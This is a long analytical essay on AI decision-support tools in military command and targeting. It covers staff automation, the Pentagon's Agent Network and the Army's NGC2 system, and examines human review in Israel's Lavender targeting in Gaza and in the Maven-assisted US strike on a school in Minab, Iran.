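In another exercise that month, students had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf also conclude from this that generative AI is unable, by design, to reason about what has no precedent. One exercise can't support so broad a claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too and far stronger models have since replaced the 2024 one they used. The exercise does show that a staff can't count on its software to notice what the staff itself has left out.

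They advise staffs to think about the problem before prompting the machine, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan, since an officer will have to brief that plan and answer for the consequences. Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, reaches a similar view in *Automating the Action Officer*. He would gladly let software route tasks to the right office. One of his own tasks was weeks overdue when it reached him, after several offices had received it by mistake. He considers analysis the riskiest step to automate, because officers may end up unable to explain their conclusions. He wants them to frame the question themselves, and he finds AI more useful for raising objections to the finished plan.

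Luke Cropsey, the Air Force general in charge of buying the service's command software, would limit AI tools so that operators can still check their output. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that if each use of AI is narrow, operators still have a fair intuition of what the answer should look like. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the approach of MASH and its successors, which join narrow tools into a longer chain whose output is harder to guess.

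### Fewer officers, more critics

Jensen and Strohmeyer argued in 2025 that a headquarters may need fewer people if software produces the estimates. The War on the Rocks article, from 2026, adds that cuts should fall hardest on the people who produce information and lightest on those with the experience to challenge it. Jobs collecting data and assembling briefings would go first. Commanders would still decide how much risk to accept.

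One argument for a smaller staff is that it needs less coordination. Every new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with every other section's. Among *n* sections there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six sections have 15 pairs to coordinate and ten have 45. A smaller command post is also more likely to survive, because it needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, which makes it harder for drones and long-range artillery to find. Ukraine's experience has made the survival argument persuasive to the US Army with or without AI.

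The article acknowledges drawbacks to relying on AI planning tools and cutting staff. A staff that stops planning by hand may be unable to do so when the network fails. A smaller staff also has fewer spare people to cover for a section chief lost in the middle of a crisis. An enemy can mislead the software with decoy formations and false signals without breaking into it, and the smaller staff would then efficiently process false information. Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for weak officers. The article argues that this gives opponents an opening to deceive Chinese headquarters, and that the United States should not take the same risk.

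Extra staff are more useful for replacing losses than for catching errors, because people who work from the same information can all make the same mistake, as Gettysburg's crew did.

The loss of skill is the hardest objection to meet, because it also undermines the plan to keep the critics. Today's experienced planners learned to find the flaws in an estimate by producing estimates for years. If a headquarters abolishes the junior jobs in which they learned this, it can rely on its present experts for perhaps a decade but will then have trouble replacing them. According to research Canter cites, AI's efficiency gains go mostly to less skilled and less experienced workers, who are the people this design would remove. An armed force could still have juniors build some estimates by hand as training, but it would then save fewer posts.

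The article proposes that the Pentagon pick one headquarters as a testbed. The trial would be worth doing if it included a full-sized staff for comparison, some deliberately false reports and a few days with the software switched off.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon went ahead with Agent Network, a tool of this kind for its regional commands. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System.

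The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This statement covers commanders' authority, but not how much they will know about an option that agents assembled in seconds from sources nobody on the staff has read, or about developments the agents omitted. The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but it announced the launch without any test results. Its claim of "within seconds" describes speed, and there is no published figure for accuracy.

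Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme who was enthusiastic about letting people across the department build their own agents, but said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. An officer can judge a colleague's estimate partly by that colleague's record, but there may be no such record for agents that anyone can build and change.

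### Who could see what in the Army's prototype

Much of the U.S. Army's planning software would run on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the system's four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, and computers and cloud services store it. A common data layer makes it available to every program, and the staff works with the applications on top. The 4th Infantry Division tested a version with Anduril, and the 25th tested a rival version with Lockheed Martin. The Army then chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer.

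When the whole staff shares one data layer, the intelligence and logistics sections no longer work from different maps, but a wrong entry can reach every section at once.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official who authorises Army systems, wrote in a memo on the early prototype that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", and that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more applications each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" because an enemy could probably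 get in and stay unnoticed.

The missing log matters as much for role allocation as the concerns about hackers and secrets that drew most of the comment on the memo. Without records like those investigators had from Vincennes, nobody could establish afterwards which officer approved a plan or whether anyone had opened the evidence behind it. The access problem also affects responsibility, because a section can hardly answer for an estimate if it doesn't know who has been using its data.

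Anduril said the memo was outdated and described problems the company had already dealt with, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the process for finding and reducing such risks. That is plausible, since early prototypes do have flaws and reviews are meant to find them. The reaction of Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, is more troubling. *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Washington Technology, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business." He wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation, which may well get a fault fixed sooner but leaves no written record for later officials to check.

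Officials told Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that, by August 2026, every application went through code scans and risk assessments before use, and that security teams kept scanning afterwards. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences during a year of trials. These accounts make it more likely that the Army has closed the gaps described in the memo, but they describe a process, not test results for access controls or logging.

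Claims about NGC2's speed need similar care. Anduril, which sells the system, says it cut the time for artillery fire by 90 percent compared with older equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*. The figure doesn't separate time saved by sending messages faster, which is pure gain, from time saved because people check less. Osborn (2026) writes of attacks "in milliseconds" and, a paragraph later, of minutes falling to seconds, but the division officer he interviewed spoke only of "higher rates of speed".

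Government evaluators have been more measured. GAO reports that after a trial in early 2026, the Army's test command found progress in all four layers and judged the communications resilient, though the trial had not stressed them to full capacity. The command left more work on poor connections and the system's vulnerabilities for later events. GAO found that the Army was collecting users' feedback and acting on it, much as Ding recommends in *Machine Failing*. It also found no detailed schedule for equipping units and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

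The largest trial took place in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days. Army leaders declared the system ready to scale, and by September *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported deliveries to a corps in Texas. Anduril expects it to be in use across I Corps, which covers the Pacific, by the end of 2027. The division commander called the system "ready, but not done". In DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026), soldiers said they valued the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also described dropped connections, equipment that overheated until someone laid a T-shirt soaked in iced water over the antennas, and applications that did not show all the data they needed. The missing data may be the most serious of these problems for an officer whose job is now to question the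 machine's estimate, because it is harder to notice than overheated equipment.

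## Target recommendation in Gaza and the time given to human checks

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two programs that help select targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender deals with people, and intelligence officers who used it say it scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant. The military and its critics agree that people approve the strikes, but disagree about how much anyone checked the targets first.

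### From surveillance data to a bombed house

The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who pool drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance. Gospel processes the data and suggests locations to target, reportedly with an estimate of likely civilian casualties. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count targets produced, not targets bombed.

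Lavender became public in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported on it for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israel-based news sites. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the process had six steps:

1. The army fed the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared.
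2. The software looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
3. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
4. An intelligence officer checked the name.
5. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their homes.
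6. The air force bombed the house.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that could raise a person's score in a system like Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. In a bombed territory, many people change phones and addresses to survive. The book does not name Lavender, and nobody outside the military has a full list of the characteristics Lavender uses.

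### The officers' testimony

The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone.

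One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The officer checked dozens a day and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval", according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. Two of the six officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

All these figures come from testimony, including the 10 percent error rate, which no outsider has audited. The 37,000 figure counts people who were marked, not people who were attacked. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's count of 15,000 targets of every kind in the first 35 days, so the army cannot have struck everyone on the list by then.

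### The military's reply

The IDF responded on the day of publication. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's statement to the Guardian, which called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF (2024) then published a longer account of its procedures, which it last updated in October 2026.

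| Stage | Abraham's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Data and score | Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. | Lavender organises existing intelligence about militants. |
| Threshold | The army sets it, and lowers it when targets run short. | The published account mentions no threshold. |
| Analyst's check | It takes about 20 seconds, with no duty to open the evidence. | An analyst must assess the evidence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. |
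| Approval of the strike | The army permits a set number of civilian deaths in advance. | An operational commander decides, after an individual assessment of each strike. |

Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. People under pressure can skip a thorough examination that the rules require. But the officers also said that the army itself had waived the examination, which the IDF says its regulations do not allow.

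The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", who described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The system he described was used in 2021, and he did not call it Lavender. But he was a commander describing his own unit's work, which is better evidence on this point than an anonymous interview.

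### Reporting in 2025 and 2026, and the records that are missing

A New York Times investigation of December 2024, which drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, provides the best support for part of the officers' story. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports the investigation's finding that the limit on expected civilian deaths in planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023. The limit fell to 10 on 5 November, and by late January nearly all such strikes needed special approval. These figures fit the claim about 15 or 20 civilians, but they do not show how long analysts spent checking names.

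*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the military acknowledges using such numbers. The military says the numbers only determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. How much this differed in practice from an allowance of 20 deaths depends on how often officers refused approval.

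In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, who insisted on anonymity for fear of retaliation. The film adds witnesses but does not independently confirm the 2024 investigation, which Abraham also led. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the testimonies do not all corroborate one another, because they cover many different subjects, and that the directors did not ask the IDF to respond. The directors say they checked testimony against classified documents and investigated individual strikes.

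In Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF responds that intelligence personnel see only the first stages of planning and speculate about the rest. This is a reasonable objection to their claims about final approvals but a weak response to the claim about 20-second checks, because checking names was the intelligence officers' own job.

Legal opinions differ too. UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, condemned the use of both systems in April 2024, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). The international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak concluded in a June 2026 paper that Israel's use of Lavender systematically violates the law. Woodcock says in an interview about the paper, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, that they relied on investigative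 journalism, so their conclusion is only as reliable as the testimony behind it. American officials told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that, in their opinion, Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict but had moved much closer to autonomous processes than the United States ever had, as she reports in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026).

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The most useful records would be the threshold in force each day, the evidence each analyst opened, the time spent on it and the number of names rejected. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether the 20-second check was common practice or the habit of a few officers, or how many people died because the software misidentified someone.

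### What twenty seconds can test

Confirming that a target is male catches one kind of mistake, such as when a militant's phone now belongs to his wife. But the officers said Lavender also sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The check would miss most of these mistakes when the person marked was a man.

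To catch such errors, an officer would have to trace the phone's history, compare personal details or read the messages behind the score. Extra time would not help an officer who spent it looking only at the score, just as reviewers cannot find an error in a faulty record by rereading it.

The check also cannot show who is in the house when the bomb falls. One soldier in *NAZA* recalled a strike on an apartment after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died.

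Later approvals don't necessarily correct a mistaken identification. A commander or lawyer who weighs civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant normally assumes that the man has been identified correctly. If he is actually a civil defence worker, killing him brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family. The word "militant" in the file can mislead reviewers in the same way as the "F-14" that an operator typed beside the airliner on the Vincennes's screen.

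An officer in this position is a nominal reviewer, whose approval is required but who lacks the evidence, time or permission to refuse it for a good reason. The approval is therefore not evidence of the officer's judgement. The system would still be at level 5 on the ten-level scale, with a human in the loop. Ben Daniel argues that sign-offs like these made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. His essay is a polemic that accuses Israel of genocide, but his point about sign-offs doesn't depend on that accusation.

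He goes too far in claiming that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. He himself reports that early in the war the prime minister told the army he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Veterans who spoke to the newspaper Haaretz also described careless targeting by people. In Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, one recalls untrained reservists marking people as targets for displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook.

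The officers knew about the 10 percent error rate, and one said that "mistakes were treated statistically". This is not quite the automation bias that Woodcock warns of. If the officers are right, the army decided to accept the errors, and a clearer display or better training would not have changed much.

Two of the officers defended this. One said that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant. The other, a senior officer called B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. is right that grief can affect judgment, and a program's errors are at least easier to measure. But the earlier procedure required officers to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant, then establish where he lived and when he was home, so it did not rest on a single angry soldier's opinion.

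The argument about time is weaker than it sounds. The army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. Checking each one for an hour would have taken about 54 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and the directorate had hundreds of people. Some targets would need far longer than an hour, and untrained reservists might not use the hour well. But a suspected junior militant asleep at home is a less urgent target than an incoming missile, and the army could have struck fewer targets until it had checked more of them.

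### Who sets the threshold

An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. Lavender could make that many errors and still classify almost all of Gaza's residents correctly, since 3,700 is fewer than two in every thousand of them. The same problem affected Patriot's software in 2003, when real missiles were rare among thousands of friendly flights.

The true number could be higher, because the 10 percent came from a sample taken at one time and the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders shouted for more targets. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers.

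To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 10 percent of them are wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 percent are wrongly marked, and brings the error rate for the whole list to 19 percent. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the 30 percent figure, because it is the error rate among the people the decision would add. A sample taken before the threshold is lowered would not reveal either of these rates.

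Whether an identification counts as wrong also depends on how "fighter" is defined. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who graded the sample used an equally loose definition, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were not fighters.

A data scientist can estimate how many militants and how many civilians each threshold would put on the list. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable in order to kill one more junior militant. That is a command decision, even if a technician enters the number, and so is the choice of how to define a militant in the training data.

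It is unclear who set the threshold. "Col. Yoav" said "we" determine it, and B. described pressure from above without saying who approved a change. Rehak says the army lowered the threshold whenever it had aircraft to spare. If so, the evidence required to kill someone depended on how many aircraft were available.

If, as the IDF says, an analyst investigates every name from scratch, the threshold would matter much less, because lowering it would only give analysts more names to investigate. The more nominal that check is, the more the choice of threshold becomes a decision about whom to kill. An armed force that shortens the check should therefore move authority over the threshold up to a commander, who sets it in a written order and has staff test a new sample after each change.

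The force also needs to learn from its strikes. According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, Ben Daniel's essay claims that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after the software had marked them, which would make the errors impossible to count. The IDF says it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. Reviews that begin with a suspected mistake can uncover individual errors. But to estimate how often a given threshold leads to a strike on the wrong person, the IDF would have to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about.

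## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school was on a target list that American planners had prepared with the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software.

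According to its users, Lavender estimated from surveillance data who was a militant. The Minab strike required no such estimate, because a US database already listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of a naval compound, but a barrier had separated the two for about ten years. Several groups of people handled the target before the launch, and none stopped it.

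### From yellow box to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, whose drones and satellites were collecting far more images than analysts could look at. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" refers to the whole programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people use the results. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, if Palantir's claims about its growth are right, roughly 80,000 a year later.

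Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system in 2024. The software can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher. A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video, draws a yellow box around it and labels it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. An officer then selects the launcher as a target. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program.

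Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Eliminating those transfers removes chances for copying errors, but it may also leave fewer people with a reason to look at the target.

Language models came later, and analysts can use them to question the data in ordinary English, summarise documents, look for patterns among thousands of detections and draft courses of action. US forces used Anthropic's Claude, among other models, in the Iran campaign, and kept using it while the Pentagon and the company fought over their contract. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites people familiar with the operations who said Claude had become central to them.

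Accounts differ on what Claude did. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters because ranking affects which targets a commander considers first, while summarising affects what the commander knows about each one.

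### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst working a ten-hour shift had about 18 minutes for analysis. Software that gathers the data could give the analyst hours to think about a few targets, or let them process many more.

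Commanders have used Maven at least partly to process more targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This example shows how human validation can become a formality even when the software requires it, though one soldier's habits don't establish how most users behave.

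The most quoted figure for Maven's efficiency comes from an assessment of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment, which CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people.

A hundredfold saving in staff is remarkable even if the comparison is rough. The corps was in an exercise while the older cell was in a war, and CSIS gives no error rate for either. The comparison also concerns targets that must be struck soon after they appear, for which speed matters most. At Minab the target was a building, and the difficulty was knowing whether an old file about it was still accurate.

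CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but there is little public evidence that rigour and judgement are preserved. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60 percent, so analysts have to validate its labels. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Neither finding explains the Minab strike, because the building's military label came from a database, not from Maven's object recognition.

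### The school and its record

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media. Anyone could have found much of this online, so this part of the account does not depend on unnamed officials.

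According to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and entered a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for American target lists. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

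MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter its data by hand. In 2020 Congress's auditors described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and targeting doctrine still treated MIDB as the authority in April 2026. MIDB holds the national no-strike lists, which identify places that forces should not attack. A school recorded in MIDB as a naval facility is therefore missing from those lists.

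The analyst had the right information, but no report describes a reliable way to get it to someone with authority over the target. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report such concerns, and why the school kept being "revalidated as a legitimate military target".

### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault on Iran. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

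Much of what is known about the planning comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They said the order left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staffs had taken hours to prepare the lists and check how each target served the operation's objectives. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The school site went into the software with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

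Intelligence analysts were meanwhile hurrying to update the records of thousands of targets. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, which relays a CNN report of July 2026, they began with the targets that forces were likely to strike first. These were mostly mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. The analysts updated most of these records before the war began, but the records of many fixed sites still held information more than ten years old.

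This order made some sense, because a mobile launcher's position can be out of date within an hour, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and nobody had looked closely at some of these records for years. The analysts also ranked sites by the danger they posed to American forces. A school mistaken for a quiet naval building would rank near the bottom, although striking it would kill the most civilians.

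CNN's sources said that the targeting software warned that the intelligence on some sites was years old and needed checking again, and that a flagged site required a senior officer's approval before it went on the target list. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". One source said the intelligence "was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

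Knowing the number of warnings would help in judging that decision. If a commander saw ten, he could have asked for ten new pictures. If hundreds of sites carried the same warning, he would have known that the whole list was doubtful but not which sites were worst, and he would have had to shorten the list or delay it. A proper update can take more than a year, as it did when American intelligence began updating critical information on targets in North Korea in 2017.

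### The strike and the death toll

US officials said American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It describes three missiles landing in the compound in quick succession, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

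Most counts put the death toll between 156 and 182. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 teachers. Early press reports fell in between. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

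Part of the gap may come from outlets using the same number for different groups. Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead, whereas Iranian state media gives it for children alone. A much lower figure of 58 also circulates, which Iran Prism (2026), an anonymous website, attributes to the rights group Hengaw. That figure counts only victims whom the group had confirmed by name.

### Vetting and validation

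American doctrine separates two checks on a target. Target vetting tests the intelligence, in this case whether the building was a naval facility. Validation tests whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation relies on the result of vetting. A working naval facility would normally be a lawful target in this war, so a lawyer who accepted that label for the building had little reason to object.

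The doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed makes vetting a finished target list an "optional process" that the joint-force commander may start. During vetting, officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a war. Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it started this vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

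Responsibility for the underlying record was divided. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database and gives each site a number, while military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence under each number up to date. Under this arrangement, each organisation can easily assume that the other has checked the record. The table lists the reported steps in order.

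| Step | Who was responsible | What reportedly happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record current | Defense Intelligence Agency, with commands and other agencies | The record still showed a military site. |
| Reporting changes at the site | Intelligence analysts | One recorded the changes in 2019, but the remark never reached the database. |
| Building the target list | Central Command planners, using Maven | The site became a recommended first-day target. |
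| Approving a record flagged as old | A senior officer | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. |
| Vetting the intelligence | The joint-force commander, who may order it | It is unclear whether anyone ordered it. |
| Assessing the danger to civilians | Central Command's civilian-harm team | The team did not review the site. |
| Validating the target | Commanders, with legal advice | The military classification went unchallenged. |
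| Deciding to strike | Commanders | They approved the strike. |

Reviewers also normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If they see something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked, and reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to.

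The New Indian Express summarises Bloomberg's finding that confidence in the site's classification stayed high at every stage. That confidence may have grown with each approval, although no approval added evidence. The Patriot crews near Karbala similarly became more confident in a false missile track when a second radar seemed to confirm it.

### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm after August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. The teams map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Straight Arrow News reported that Central Command's team fell from ten people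 to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had only days to examine 100 each. But these specialists had an advantage over most other reviewers because they started by asking where civilians were. They could have found this school by mapping the schools in Minab, whereas a reviewer who started from the military file would first have needed a reason to doubt it.

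### Old data, software or haste

In an article published less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed people. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, said that the thousands of people who build target lists years in advance had missed the changes or failed to record them. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and this target was fixed. Similarly, Ihor Matviyuk, a drone maker in Ukraine who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the forces had almost certainly struck the coordinates they were given.

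Later reporting supports this explanation of how the error began, but it doesn't explain why the error went uncorrected until the launch. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search would have turned up the school. A search probably would have found it, but nobody seems to have made the software responsible for running one.

Bloomberg's September article adds a second explanation. Officials in the inquiry said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not say why those people expected this.

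A Palantir spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor ..." and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

Palantir's reply may be correct about the contract, but it does not address the officials' complaint, which was about what users believed. A user's belief about what a program checks depends on its screens, the training and what colleagues say, as well as on the contract. A user who sees a target on a polished map that combines more than 150 data sources could reasonably suppose that those sources have been compared with one another.

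CNN's July 2026 report gives the third explanation, that commanders saw the warnings about old data and went ahead to save time. At first this seems to contradict Bloomberg's account that staff wrongly expected the software to warn them. If the software was issuing warnings, staff could hardly have been wrong to expect them.

Both accounts could be true if different people saw different screens. According to CNN, the warnings appeared when someone proposed a site for the target list, and a senior officer could approve the site anyway. People who opened the target in Maven afterwards may have seen no warning and assumed that the data was current. No official has confirmed this. The inquiry could settle the question by establishing where the warnings appeared and whether they stayed attached to a target after approval.

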